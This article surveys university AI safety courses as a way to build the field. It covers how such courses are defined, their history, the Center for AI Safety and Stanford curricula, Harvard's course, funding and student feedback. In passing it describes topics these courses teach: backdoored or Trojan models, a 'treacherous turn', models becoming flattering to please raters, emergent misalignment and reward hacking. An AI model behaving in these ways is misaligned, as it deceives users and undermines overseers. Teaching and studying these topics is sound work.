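# Faculty-taught university AI safety courses as a way to build the field

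## What counts as a faculty-taught AI safety course

AI safety is research and policy work on preventing harm from AI systems, ranging from the failures of present systems to catastrophe. For most of the subject's history, people learned it outside the classroom, through papers, online forums and student-run reading groups. Around 2022, universities began teaching it as an ordinary subject, with a catalogue number, credit, grades and an academic in charge. The practice has spread quickly since 2023.

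Some people who want more AI safety researchers see faculty-taught courses as a form of field-building, which means increasing the number and skill of people working on a problem rather than working on it directly. They propose listing AI safety in the course catalogue, so that students find it while choosing next term's modules, just as they find databases or cryptography. Students would not need to belong to a club or already worry about AI, and the hours would count towards their degree. It is hard to judge whether this produces more or better researchers than a reading group does without first deciding what counts as a course.

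### Four arrangements

A faculty-taught course is one in a university's catalogue that students take for credit and that an academic employed by the university is responsible for. A clear example is *AI Alignment*, a three-credit course that Scott Niekum, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, taught in spring 2026. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. Programming homework, written critiques of the readings and in-class quizzes each made up a fifth of the grade, and a project made up the remaining two fifths.

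Berkeley has a student-led version that also carries credit. Students design courses and teach them to other students through DeCal, the Program for Democratic Education at Cal. The Berkeley AI Safety Student Initiative runs one on AI safety, which *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes as a mix of readings, reflections and small coding projects. A faculty member must sponsor each DeCal course. UC Berkeley asks for the sponsor's letter of support, a syllabus and a worksheet on the number of units, which go to a committee of the Academic Senate. Campus Reform, a conservative news site, quotes university guidance that the student instructor only recommends grades to the sponsor (*Berkeley students teach peers about 'whiteness,' 'decolonizing'*) and reports that DeCal courses are pass/fail (*Berkeley for-credit 'Copwatch' course co-hosted by group that promoted '#AbolishICE'*).

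On paper, a DeCal nearly meets the definition of a faculty-taught course, since a professor signs for it and students earn real credit. For the distinction to be useful, "responsible" has to mean that the professor sets the reading and assessment and decides the marks, rather than just signing for the course.

A student reading group is a voluntary, ungraded series of meetings, usually about eight weeks long, that students run to discuss set readings. A current example is *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), run by the student group MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). Participants meet weekly in small sections with an experienced facilitator to discuss topics such as forecasts of AI progress, deceptive behaviour in models, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and governance. MAIA assigns no work outside the meetings.

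Anyone may teach from published course material, such as textbooks, recorded lectures, problem sets, and guides for discussion leaders. It has no students of its own until someone adopts it, and the same material can be used in any of the other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who sets the content | University credit | Who decides the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty-taught course | An academic employed by the university | Yes | That academic |
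| Student-led course for credit | Students, with a faculty sponsor | Yes, pass/fail at Berkeley | The sponsor, on the students' recommendation |
| Student reading group | Students | No | Nobody |
| Published course material | Its author, often outside any university | None of its own | Depends on who adopts it |

### Hard cases

CS120, Stanford's Introduction to AI Safety, is probably the best-known course of this kind. According to Stanford's profile of Max Lamparth, he created it, and professors Clark Barrett, Steve Luby and Paul Edwards advised on research and teaching. Lamparth was then a postdoctoral fellow, which is a temporary research post, and not a professor. In other respects the course is conventional. The autumn 2025 syllabus (Stanford, 2025) has letter grades, weekly quizzes, compulsory attendance and a final project worth a third of the mark, and it directs students with concerns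 about the classroom to Barrett. People may audit the course but get no official record of it.

CS120 counts as faculty-taught because the postdoctoral fellow who teaches it is an academic on the university's staff. Requiring a professor would exclude the course even though students wouldn't notice a difference. The distinction may matter later, because fellowships end, which makes a course that depends on one more fragile than a course in a professor's regular teaching load.

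Introduction to ML Safety is structured like a university course, but it does not count as faculty-taught because a nonprofit ran it and it carried no university credit. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, designed it with lectures, readings, written homework and coding assignments, partly so that universities could adopt it. The notice for one run, *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)* (2023), describes an eight-week programme, online by default, with in-person sections possible at some universities. The course demands more work than most reading groups, but it belongs with published material, plus an online programme built around that material. A catalogue course would count if its lecturer used Hendrycks's videos and problem sets.

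This has also happened with the AI Safety Atlas, a textbook published by another nonprofit, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). According to CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses*, the Atlas supported seven two-hour sessions and a project within the MVA master's programme at ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay, two of France's grandes écoles. Several ten-day bootcamps and a seven-week reading group at the University of British Columbia used the same book. Who wrote the textbook is therefore a poor guide to the kind of course. The Paris course counts as faculty-taught because it is part of a degree, provided that an academic at the school is responsible for it. CeSIA also offers certificates to people who attend 80% of a course's sessions and complete its requirements, but these are not university credit.

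UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026) is the hardest example to classify because it belongs in two rows of the table. Will Fithian, a statistician, and Wes Holliday, a philosopher, organised it in spring 2026 with a doctoral student. It was billed as a reading group and ran like one, with one or two papers a week, a presentation by a member and a discussion. A limited number of participants could enrol for two units of credit in return for regular attendance and a group project. It was a small faculty-taught course for those students and a reading group run by academics for everyone else.

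### An early plan to persuade universities

The idea of using a course to get AI safety into universities is older than nearly all of the courses. In 2017 a writer with the username toonalfrink posted *Announcing AASAA* (Accelerating AI Safety Adoption in Academia) on LessWrong, a forum where much early writing on AI safety appeared. The writer estimated that the field had about 50 researchers and argued that it was unpopular mainly because students never came across it, since most academics spend their careers on a topic that interested them as students. The plan was to distil the scattered literature into a free online course, then use the finished course to convince universities that they could teach the subject.

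The whole proposal depended on the belief that a sizeable share of students would enter the field if they learned about it early. Toonalfrink said that somebody should check this, and conceded in the comments that the part about convincing academics was "still a bit vague".

The project, renamed Road To AI Safety Excellence (RAISE) according to LessWrong's page of that title, lasted about two years. According to the founder's *RAISE post-mortem*, more than 80 people volunteered to write material, but most did not turn up consistently. Donations paid for roughly one full-time worker on a low wage, with never more than two months' money in hand, until a move to cheap shared housing let the team grow to about four. Then one large safety organisation declined to continue its funding, and a grant-making fund turned down an application. An insider also said that the field needed better research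 more than it needed a greater quantity of research. The founder stopped in 2019. Nothing in the post-mortem suggests that the campaign to persuade universities ever began.

In a note added in November 2021, RAISE's founder attributed the failure to writing everything from scratch, whereas the Cambridge reading-group programme that later became AI Safety Fundamentals used existing readings and could concentrate on delivery. A critic replying to *why were people skeptical about raise* thought the team had no experience of alignment research and so taught the obvious things instead of the useful ones. The person who posed that question gave a third reason for the closure, a trial that found no significant improvement, which does not appear in the founder's account. If the critic was right, RAISE lacked a teacher who does research in the subject, which a university can supply. One reader of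 the 2017 announcement had similarly argued that universities succeed largely because they get researchers to teach.

### Courses since 2018

University courses began differently, with academics who had become interested in AI safety and decided to teach it. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell taught a graduate course at Berkeley on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence in 2018. Few similar courses followed in the next five years. In autumn 2023 Elad Hazan ran an advanced seminar at Princeton, AI Safety & Alignment. Hazan's page *Teaching* lists its topics as AI risks, alignment methods, interpretability and game theory. The same term, a philosopher taught a course on AI risk that assumed no knowledge of AI and little of philosophy. *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* describes the syllabus.

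In early 2024 Roger Grosse taught AI alignment to graduate students at the University of Toronto. As far as he knew, it was the fifth time anyone had taught the subject as a regular course at a major university, and three of the earlier four courses were less than six months old. About half of Grosse's course covered idealised models of powerful AI systems, and the rest covered practical techniques for language models. Students presented papers on topics that had a solid published literature, and Grosse lectured on topics whose ideas were scattered across the internet. He warned the class that most of the lecture topics had never been part of a course like this one.

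That tally was soon out of date. By spring 2025 Princeton had another seminar, *AI Safety & Alignment* (2025), in which Peter Henderson graded students partly on debates where they attacked or defended a research paper. In autumn 2025, Harvard (2025) offered a graduate course and Yu-Xiang Wang taught *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025) at UC San Diego. UC Santa Barbara's *AI Alignment* (2026) followed in the winter, and then Niekum's course at Amherst. That summer, three instructors at the University of Tübingen in Germany taught *AI Safety* (2026), a lecture course with exercises, worth six credit points and aimed at master's students. Tan and colleagues had already taught a seven-week graduate course to 35 students at a science and engineering university in Japan in 2024.

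The Fields Institute, a mathematics research centre in Toronto, runs graduate courses that several universities share. Yevgeny Liokumovich, a Toronto professor, is teaching its *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026) in autumn 2026, in person and over Zoom, with room for 60 students. Students at the institute's sponsoring and affiliate universities attend free, and others pay 500 Canadian dollars. A university with nobody able to teach AI safety can therefore offer its students a course in it. The suggested materials include lecture notes from Grosse's course and from others at Cornell and Harvard, so teachers starting now have more material to borrow than Grosse had.

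Nobody seems to have published a full count of these courses. Tan and colleagues reviewed syllabuses from several countries, but they call their scan "illustrative rather than exhaustive". Counting is difficult partly because of the length and status of some offerings. Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025), for instance, lasted five days. The larger difficulty is that "safety" can be read broadly. The course list of Stanford's Center for AI Safety includes navigation for autonomous systems, state estimation and feedback control, which engineers taught long before language models became a concern. By that standard, most engineering schools would have safety courses. The number of courses that fit Grosse's narrower reading has still clearly grown since 2024, but the examples do not provide a full count.

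### Electives and requirements

The 2017 argument was about exposure, and only a course required for the degree guarantees it. An elective reaches students who see it in the catalogue and are interested. They are a wider group than the people who join a club, though how much wider is an open question. None of the courses above appears to be required.

The best evidence on degree requirements comes from the United States. In *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.*, Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026) searched the websites of 569 institutions that produce 86% of the country's computer science graduates. In April 2026 they found 73 undergraduate majors and 89 minors in AI, and they could read the full requirements for 66 of the majors and 87 of the minors.

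| Course | Majors requiring it (of 66) | Minors requiring it (of 87) |
|---|---|---|
| General AI | 92% | 78.2% |
| AI ethics or responsible AI | 37.9% | 24.1% |

The table has no row for safety because Muzny and colleagues did not use it as a category. Their closest category is "Responsible/Ethical AI". Some courses in it may teach a good deal of safety, and others may cover only bias and privacy. The 37.9% is therefore a figure for ethics and should not be quoted as the share of AI majors that require safety, which remains unknown. Muzny and colleagues also left individual electives for later research, so their survey cannot fill the gap in the count of courses either.

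These are also degrees in AI, which one would expect to have the most room for such a course. Ordinary computer science departments offer fewer AI courses. In a Computing Research Association survey, summarised in *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025), 56 of 149 academic units responded, and only 34% of those offered more than two distinct undergraduate AI courses in 2023–24.

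Computer science departments do have a common reference point in the curriculum guidelines that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society publish about once a decade. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence joined them for the latest edition, CS2023. The guidelines separate electives from the computer science core, which ACM's *Introduction to Knowledge Model* (2024) defines as what every graduate must know. According to Eaton and Epstein's *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum*, this core now includes 16 hours of AI out of 270. Muzny and colleagues give 12 because they exclude four hours that AI shares with other subjects. The 2013 edition had no AI hours in its equivalent core.

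Three of the 16 hours go to applications and societal impact. The allotment was two hours until reviewers of a draft asked for more on ethics and generative models, according to ACM's *AI Gamma Revision Report* (2023). In those three hours, a class should examine one application of AI and the questions it raises about ethics, fairness, trust, privacy, human oversight and sustainability. Oversight and trust overlap with AI safety, but Eaton and Epstein's summary of the required topics mentions neither alignment nor catastrophic risk, and three hours is about one week of a typical course.

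The task force wrote CS2023 to last ten years, so a revision that added safety to the core might not appear until the early 2030s. Departments don't have to wait for it, because the core hours are a minimum. Eaton and Epstein encourage programmes with more room to exceed them, and Muzny and colleagues found no documented case of a university applying the guidelines to its whole curriculum.

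## What the Center for AI Safety and Stanford courses teach

Lecturers who want to teach AI safety have no standard syllabus. Two of the most developed courses they can draw on are Introduction to ML Safety, which the Center for AI Safety published for anyone to use, and Stanford's CS120. The courses share many technical topics, such as how to stop people from tricking a model and how to see what goes on inside one. They differ most in how they handle existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

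### Introduction to ML Safety

Hendrycks worked on the Introduction to ML Safety course for eight months before the Center for AI Safety released it in August 2022. ML, or machine learning, is the practice of training software on data instead of writing its rules by hand. In *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, Hendrycks and two colleagues named three gaps they wanted to fill.

- No course introduced students to empirical safety research, which means running experiments on machine learning systems. For a conceptual overview, they recommended Richard Ngo's reading-group curriculum AGI Safety Fundamentals, which later became AI Safety Fundamentals.
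- No course had the lectures, readings and assignments that would make a university likely to adopt it. Critch and Russell had taught theirs at Berkeley in 2018, so the gap was more in ready-made material than in teaching.
- Most resources expected readers to be unusually open to the idea of existential risk. The authors thought this gap was perhaps the most important, because they wanted to recruit machine learning researchers who might not be.

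The 23 planned lectures fall into seven parts. For background, the course opens with a lecture on why safety matters and a review of deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's language models. Three lectures on safety engineering follow. Its designers didn't know whether making AI safe would resemble making cars, planes or ordinary software safe, so they started with lessons that had held up across many industries. One is the Swiss cheese model, in which every safeguard has holes and engineers stack several so that the holes rarely line up. Another lecture covers black swans, extreme events without precedent.

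The next part is robustness, which means keeping a model's behaviour acceptable on strange, rare or hostile inputs. A hostile input might be a photograph altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make an image classifier mislabel it.

Five lectures then cover monitoring, which means spotting problems before they grow. Students learn to detect unusual inputs and to check whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. They also learn about Trojans, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants through the training data and later triggers with a particular input. The course includes Trojans mainly because the same detection methods might catch a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it has a chance to do otherwise.

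Hendrycks and his colleagues define alignment here as reducing the hazards that come from a model pursuing the wrong goals. One lecture separates honesty, where a model's output matches its internal representations, from truthfulness, where the output is correct. A model can therefore be honest but wrong. The lecture on reducing power-seeking wasn't ready at launch because there was so little experimental work to teach. The part on systemic safety covers the world around the model, with lectures on forecasting, cyberdefence and cooperation between AI systems.

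The last part has five lectures, mostly on existential risk, which the opening lecture also introduces. They cover the general arguments, specific ways a catastrophe could happen, and how to do safety research without also making AI more powerful. The authors called this order typical of a topics course, where the wider importance of the material comes at the end. Students finish by writing a reflection that encourages them to judge the arguments for themselves.

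### The disaster risk equation

The safety engineering lectures include an equation that connects the middle parts of the course. An oil and gas engineer quotes it in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, a review from soon after the launch:

Risk = vulnerability × hazard exposure × hazard

A hazard is a source of harm, and its size depends on how likely and severe it is. Exposure is how much people come into contact with the hazard, and vulnerability is how easily that contact hurts them.

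The engineer discusses a wet floor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a corridor is wet one day in ten, 200 people walk along it each day, and one in 1,000 crossings on a wet floor ends in a broken wrist. Multiplying these gives 0.1 × 200 × 0.001 = 0.02 expected broken wrists a day, or one every 50 days. Fixing the leaking pipe reduces the hazard, a sign that sends people another way reduces exposure, and shoes with better grip reduce vulnerability. Halving any one of the three halves the risk, and halving all three cuts it to an eighth, or one broken wrist every 400 days.

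According to the course's *Schedule* from early 2023, the same lecture covers the ability to cope. For example, a nearby hospital makes a broken wrist less serious. As the engineer pointed out, recovering from an existential catastrophe is impossible, so only prevention helps.

The course matches alignment with reducing the hazard, monitoring with reducing exposure, and robustness with reducing vulnerability. The engineer liked the use of established industrial methods but found these pairings hard to follow, because exposure means putting yourself in the way of a hazard, whereas monitoring reveals a hazard that nobody had noticed. Thomas Woodside, who helped to create the course, replied that a detector could recognise situations that are dangerous for an AI system and stop people from using it there.

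That answer works for monitoring, but the equation is still confusing because the AI system's role changes. In robustness research the model is what is in danger, like the person who slips, while in alignment research it is the hazard, like the wet floor. A lecturer who uses the equation should say each time what is in danger and from what.

The engineer also doubted that techniques developed for image classifiers would carry over to much more powerful systems. Woodside agreed, but thought the techniques gave some insight into robustness in general. The lectures came out before ChatGPT, so anyone teaching from them now would need to add a lot about language models.

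### ML Safety Scholars and later versions

The Center for AI Safety first tried the course in summer 2022 through ML Safety Scholars, an online programme mostly for undergraduates. Woodside, who managed the programme, reports that it received more than 450 applications and admitted just over 100 people. Of these, 63 graduated and 41 dropped out.

The programme lasted ten weeks and taught general machine learning and deep learning before safety. Students found the deep learning so hard that they spent about two weeks on safety instead of the planned three. The workload was heavy, and 47% of graduates reported working more than 30 hours a week. Applicants had to say whether they were available for 30 to 40 hours a week, but many students assumed the figure was exaggerated. The Center paid a stipend of $4,500, and most graduates said they wouldn't have taken part without it.

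In a survey afterwards, 44 of the 63 graduates said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said less important. The survey excluded students who had dropped out. Its results also can't isolate the effect of the lectures, because Woodside assigned conceptual readings every week, including Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Woodside considered the readings important because the online courses focused on machine learning and didn't give students the same foundation.

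The programme was also a weak test of whether the course could persuade people who weren't already concerned. Woodside's team advertised it on LessWrong and through effective altruism groups and forums. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members are concerned about existential risk from AI. Only a small group of the students had no background in the movement.

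The Center later ran the eight-week online programmes. Hendrycks and his colleagues had also invited anyone interested in running the course at a university to contact them, but no professor appears to have taught all of it for credit.

The Center's later teaching material is for a wider audience. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) treats safety as a problem for society as well as for machine learning. The textbook and its online course still cover safety engineering and black swans, and add competition between AI developers, safety standards and international treaties. A free, shortened and updated version is available on Coursera. Its three modules cover what AI can do and what drives its progress, the major risks, and governance. None of them is mainly about research methods, so a lecturer who wants to train students for experimental work will get more from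 the 2022 lectures or from a university syllabus such as CS120.

### CS120 in 2024 and 2025

Lamparth first taught Introduction to AI Safety in spring 2024, when students could enrol through either computer science or Stanford's programme in science, technology and society. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Courses* page lists the science, technology and society version alongside Preventing Human Extinction, which two of Lamparth's advisers, Edwards and Luby, teach. According to the description of Lamparth's course, many AI experts believe there is an "urgent need" for technical and social progress on the risks of increasingly capable AI.

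By autumn 2024 the emphasis had changed. According to its description (Stanford, 2024), the Stanford course would focus on current solutions and their limitations, mainly through computer science papers, with some discussion of future risks. Stanford kept that description in 2025 but rearranged the classes.

| Week | Autumn 2024 | Autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What safe AI means; optional machine learning recap | The same |
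| 2 | Reward functions, alignment and human preferences | The same |
| 3 | Guest on aligning and evaluating language models; the effect of data | Guest on validating AI systems; the effect of data |
| 4 | Robustness and attacks; what AI safety needs today | What AI safety needs today; guest on social choice theory |
| 5 | Guest on decisions in safety-critical settings; interpretability | Guests on AI and mental health; attacks and systems of several AIs |
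| 6 | Guests on ethics and on validating AI systems | Interpretability; formal methods and safe interaction with people |
| 7 | Explaining models without access to their insides | What intelligence is and whether it wants anything; guest on jailbreaks |
| 8 | Problems with treating AI as human; guest on technical governance | Evaluation and governance; guest on the science of model behaviour |
| 9 | Guest; what intelligence is and whether it wants anything | Supervising advanced AI; guest |
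| 10 | No classes | No classes |
| 11 | Explaining model behaviour at scale; supervising advanced AI | Optional work on final projects |

The second week shows how the course approaches alignment. Developers train language models partly on people's judgements of their answers, but those judgements are an imperfect guide to what people need. A model that learns to please its raters may become flattering or overconfident. In a 2026 interview with Donna Obeid, Lamparth said that training produces both faults, so part of the remedy has to be in the training. The lecture on supervising advanced AI covers a harder version of this problem, in which people can't easily check whether the model's work is right.

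The biggest change in 2025 was the guest speakers, who came from OpenAI, Anthropic, the University of Chicago, Berkeley and the AI research lab Transluce, as well as Stanford. The class on mental health added a harm that can already affect chatbot users. The course cut interpretability from two lectures to one and dropped the lecture on treating AI as human. Governance no longer had its own class, but Lamparth had started a separate course on it in winter 2025.

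Assessment changed less. Both years had weekly quizzes, compulsory attendance and a project worth a third of the grade. Students have a week to complete each quiz, and later quizzes are smaller to leave time for the project. For the project, students can run an experiment, review the literature or write policy recommendations, so they don't all need to be strong programmers. They must cite research from outside the reading list. They also write two peer reviews, whose quality counted for a tenth of the grade in 2024 and a twelfth in 2025.

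CS120 probably didn't run in 2026. In late November of that year, the course website still showed the autumn 2025 classes, which would be odd if another class were about to finish. Stanford's *Course Schedule* doesn't list CS120 for spring 2026 or the following winter, but this is weaker evidence because the spring schedule also omits AI as Technology Accelerator, a different course that Lamparth's Stanford profile lists for that term.

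Lamparth taught CS120 all three times it is known to have run. He is now a research fellow in the Technology Policy Accelerator at the Hoover Institution, a public policy research centre at Stanford. No one appears to have taken over the course.

### How much to say about existential risk

None of the lecture titles in either CS120 syllabus mentions existential risk. The closest topics are supervising advanced AI and whether an intelligent system would want anything. Attendance at the lecture on the latter topic was optional in 2025, and Lamparth provided a recording. Scheduling may have been the reason, because the lecture fell on Election Day, and the class hadn't met on Election Day in 2024.

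Existential risk does appear in both syllabuses, in a note on diversity. The teaching team writes that white men in high-income countries have produced much of the recent writing on the subject, especially on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. The team says it has chosen work from a broader range of scholars, and asks students to consider how authors' social, economic and political positions shape their views. This may help students notice what an author has overlooked, but to decide whether AI poses an existential risk, they would also need to study the arguments for and against that claim.

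Lamparth's choice of topics seems to reflect his own concerns. When Obeid asked which risks worried him most over the next two to five years, he named premature deployment in areas such as mental health support and military decisions, and the concentration of power in a few companies. There is no sign that he left out existential risk to satisfy the department.

A course that a department readily accepts may still disappoint people who promote university courses because they fear a catastrophe. It could teach students to make an image classifier harder to fool without explaining why anyone thinks AI might threaten humanity, and some of those students might then choose research that does little about the threat. Even in Introduction to ML Safety, the engineer who wrote *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* struggled to connect many of the topics to the overall aim. The engineer also wanted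 concrete accounts of how present systems could lead to disaster, but found mostly brief arguments and the opinions of famous people. Woodside replied that this part of the course was still unfinished.

A commenter on the review defended the limited emphasis on existential risk. Some students already worry about it, and others are interested only in the technical content. If a course dwells on existential risk, the commenter argued, the second group may think they must accept those arguments before they can work on robustness or monitoring. They may also be less likely to recommend the course, so fewer people would encounter the arguments. The engineer replied that removing the section might be better than including it without properly engaging with the arguments.

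The commenter has a good case for starting with accepted research, since a student who never enrols learns nothing from the course. The case for leaving out existential risk is weaker. It is unknown for both courses how many students who come for the technical content later take an interest in existential risk, but they are less likely to if nobody explains it to them. Leaving the explanation until the last week is also risky, because earlier material can overrun, as the deep learning material did in ML Safety Scholars.

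Woodside later wished the summer programme had included more counterarguments, such as those by the researcher Katja Grace. A class could present the case for existential risk alongside serious objections without requiring anyone to accept it. In CS120, this would be one of about 18 classes.

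## What it takes to run a course, and what students report

Ready-made lectures and syllabuses save a new lecturer a lot of preparation, but someone still has to choose the students, supervise and mark their projects, and find money for computing. The fullest account of this work comes from Harvard, where Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works part-time at OpenAI, first taught CS 2881R in autumn 2025. Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, described the logistics in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* to help other universities run similar courses.

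### Harvard's course, from entry to final project

Before Barak's AI safety course began, 274 people filled in an interest form. Barak wrote in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) that he would cap the class to keep discussion workable and because computing was limited. Harvard and MIT students who wanted a seat had to submit "homework zero" a month before the first lecture, replicating a version of a published result on emergent misalignment. In emergent misalignment, further training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a language model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Barak offered each person up to $40 towards computing costs.

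The staff chose about 70 students based on their homework, interest and background. Around half were experienced undergraduates. The rest were graduate students, and Rinberg guesses that a fifth of those were doing PhDs. Barak had four teaching assistants.

The course website for Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) lists 13 weekly lectures of nearly three hours each, with compulsory attendance. Students read papers beforehand and commented on them in Perusall, an online group annotation tool, and Barak used the comments to see what had confused them. In most weeks, about four students also volunteered to present a small experiment related to the lecture, for no marks. Partway through the term, Barak reported in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025) that the experiments were going well, though he had earlier worried that groups would have too little time to produce anything. He thought that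 hearing about dead ends might be more useful to researchers than seeing a finished product.

The main assignments were two projects, whereas Stanford's CS120 combines one project with weekly quizzes. For the first, each group replicated one of five papers the staff suggested, then changed something, such as the prompts, model or dataset, to see whether the result still held. For the second, students wrote a paper of five to ten pages and presented a poster, usually in groups of two to four. They could extend a replication or try something new.

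Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) class produced about 23 final projects. One project listed on the course page investigates subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's hidden traits from seemingly unrelated data. For instance, a model can pick up another's preference for owls from lists of numbers. Two other groups tried to identify an unnamed model by asking it as few questions as possible.

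Barak offered to reimburse each group for roughly $50 of computing costs on the first project and $500 on the second. If all 23 groups had claimed the full $500, the final projects would have cost $11,500, but most groups spent much less.

### Staff time and willing students

Rinberg's account suggests that staff time was harder to provide than computing. About two weeks after receiving the final assignment, each group had to write a one-page proposal and meet an assistant. Most groups went to Rinberg, who describes himself as the most "AI safety pilled" of the staff, meaning the most convinced that the subject matters. He had to limit each meeting strictly to 30 minutes. He also compiled a long list of project ideas from other researchers, but only about five groups chose from it. He wasn't sure the list had been worth the effort, though he would probably make it again.

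He concluded that the course needed a great professor and assistants willing to give it a lot of time and energy. He expects it to take less work in later years, once the assignments and marking schemes exist.

In Harvard's official evaluation (2025), one student wrote that a single hardworking assistant had devised the assignments while the professor and the other assistants were "rather tuned-out". Feedback on students' work was the weakest part of the course. Nine of the 32 students who rated it called it fair or unsatisfactory, and its average of 3.59 out of 5 was slightly below the department's. The course had about one staff member for every 14 students. A department that can spare only a lecturer and one assistant would need a smaller class or simpler projects.

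The course also depended on having students who wanted to learn and would give the staff the benefit of the doubt. The staff played down grades, gave loose instructions and sometimes set assignments before the marking schemes were ready, so Rinberg doubts that it would have gone as well if it had been an undergraduate course. Homework zero selected for experience and motivation, which probably mattered more than degree level, since about half the class were undergraduates.

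This is in tension with the argument that a catalogue course reaches students who would never join a club. Only about a quarter of the people who expressed interest ended up in the class. It is unclear how many of the others the staff turned away and how many never did the homework, but someone only mildly curious about AI safety is unlikely to spend part of the summer replicating a paper. A course designed to reach that person would need clearer instructions and more marking, and so more staff time per student.

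Choosing homework is another difficulty. Rinberg likes replication because it is hard to do but easy to check, since the assistant can compare the student's version of a paper's main figure with the original. Students must also change something, which stops them from simply running a coding agent on the paper's original code. Harvard encouraged students to use AI for their assignments, so it set more ambitious projects. Rinberg thought this worked well enough, but warned that AI tools might eventually make even the modified replications too easy. Coding agents have improved greatly since that class, so anyone who borrows the assignment now should first try it on a current agent, and may have to give more of the marks for how well students explain and defend their results in person.

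### The 2026 edition

Barak taught the course again in autumn 2026, though one student who liked it had doubted in the 2025 evaluation that Harvard would ever offer it again. The lecture notes that Barak (2026) published, again written by groups of students, show a similar format with some changes to the programme. Nicholas Carlini, who had spoken about attacks on models in 2025, gave a separate lecture on cyber capabilities in the second week. Economics moved from the ninth lecture to the fifth, with the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones as guests. The sixth lecture covered grading and reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. The student authors included second-year undergraduates, so the course was still not limited to graduate students.

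### Who pays

Companies have supplied some of the computing. One Harvard student thanked Barak for providing OpenAI credits. In UC San Diego's 2025 course, students trained models with Tinker, a service that the AI company Thinking Machines provided. The university said recognising the sponsor did not influence grading, content or academic policies.

Philanthropists have mostly offered to pay for academics' time. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, invited academics in any country to apply for course development grants. The money could go on summer salary, graduate assistants, guest speakers (up to $10,000) or a teaching buyout, which pays a university to release an academic from other teaching. A mid-career academic who wanted summer salary or a buyout could expect about $30,000 to $50,000 in total.

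The programme also covered biosecurity, effective altruism and longtermism. For courses on AI alignment, Open Philanthropy wanted lecturers to discuss the risks, "especially potential existential risks", and explain how technical research relates to them. It cared most about existential risks, which CS120 plays down, though it also welcomed critical perspectives.

Open Philanthropy hoped that grantees would teach each course at least three times but didn't require it. A $40,000 grant for a class of 30 comes to about $1,330 per student if the course runs once, and about $440 if it runs three times. After teaching the course, grantees had to send in the syllabus, enrolment figures, student evaluations and half a page on how the teaching had gone.

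Two of the grants show the range:

- In August 2023 the University of Utah received $31,773 so that Daniel Brown could develop a course on human-AI alignment, according to Open Philanthropy's *University of Utah — Course on Human-AI Alignment* (2023).
- Open Philanthropy recommended $58,141 for Ben Levinstein at the University of Illinois to develop Computation and Humanity's Future, a course on alignment and other topics where computer science meets philosophy.

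Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money, records a $94,600 grant to Johns Hopkins University for buyouts to give Anqi Liu time to explore and prepare for AI safety work. The grant also covered a retreat with Liu's doctoral students. It didn't pay for a new course, but a university where nobody knows the subject well enough to teach it may first have to give a professor time to learn it.

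In September 2025 Open Philanthropy was still accepting applications for course grants "until further notice". It has since been renamed Coefficient Giving, and it is unclear whether the grant programme continued. Its current call for proposals, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, doesn't mention the old grants but includes in-person and online courses among the training the funder might support. Coefficient Giving accepts applications at any time and expects to decide most of them within three months.

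In the comments on Rinberg's post, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker invited faculty and graduate students at research universities to fill in a form if they wanted to run a version of the Harvard seminar, and said the funder might help with administrative costs. The grantmaker didn't mention paying for assistants, whose time Rinberg considered essential.

### What students reported

Student evaluations are available for Harvard and for the seven-week course that Tan and colleagues taught at Shibaura Institute of Technology in Japan in 2024. The Shibaura course was easier to imitate. It met once a week for three and a half hours and involved no programming. Students worked in seven groups to analyse how AI systems fail and plan ways to test for and reduce those failures. Attendance counted for 20% of the mark, a midterm presentation for 30%, and a final presentation and report for 50%.

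| Questionnaire | Replies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard, official | 44 of 65 students (68%), of whom 35 rated the course overall | Average of 4.43 out of 5, against 3.99 for the department |
| Harvard, run by the staff | 21 of 69 (30%) | Mostly favourable comments |
| Shibaura | 19 of 35 (54%) | 16 satisfied (84%), 2 neutral, 1 dissatisfied |

The two Harvard questionnaires were anonymous, and many students may have answered both, so the two sets of replies can't be added together. The staff's own questionnaire is weaker evidence because Rinberg had ChatGPT summarise the answers and did very little filtering afterwards.

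At Harvard, students particularly liked the guest speakers and the projects. They complained that the staff announced the final project too late and spread information across Slack, Perusall, Google Forms and a separate website. The work wasn't heavy for a graduate course. Students reported working an average of five and a half hours a week outside class, and 10 of the 32 who rated the course's difficulty called it easy or very easy. Several wanted more technical material.

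Some Shibaura students also asked for coding or demonstrations, but a few there thought the course had too many guest lectures. For each of three learning goals (machine learning basics, applications, and ethics and safety), about four fifths of the 19 respondents said they had achieved it at least somewhat, and two said they hadn't achieved it at all. Tan and colleagues suggest that some students had too little background in machine learning, found the compressed timetable hard to keep up with, or had expected to write code. They plan to add a short primer before the course and brief demonstrations in class.

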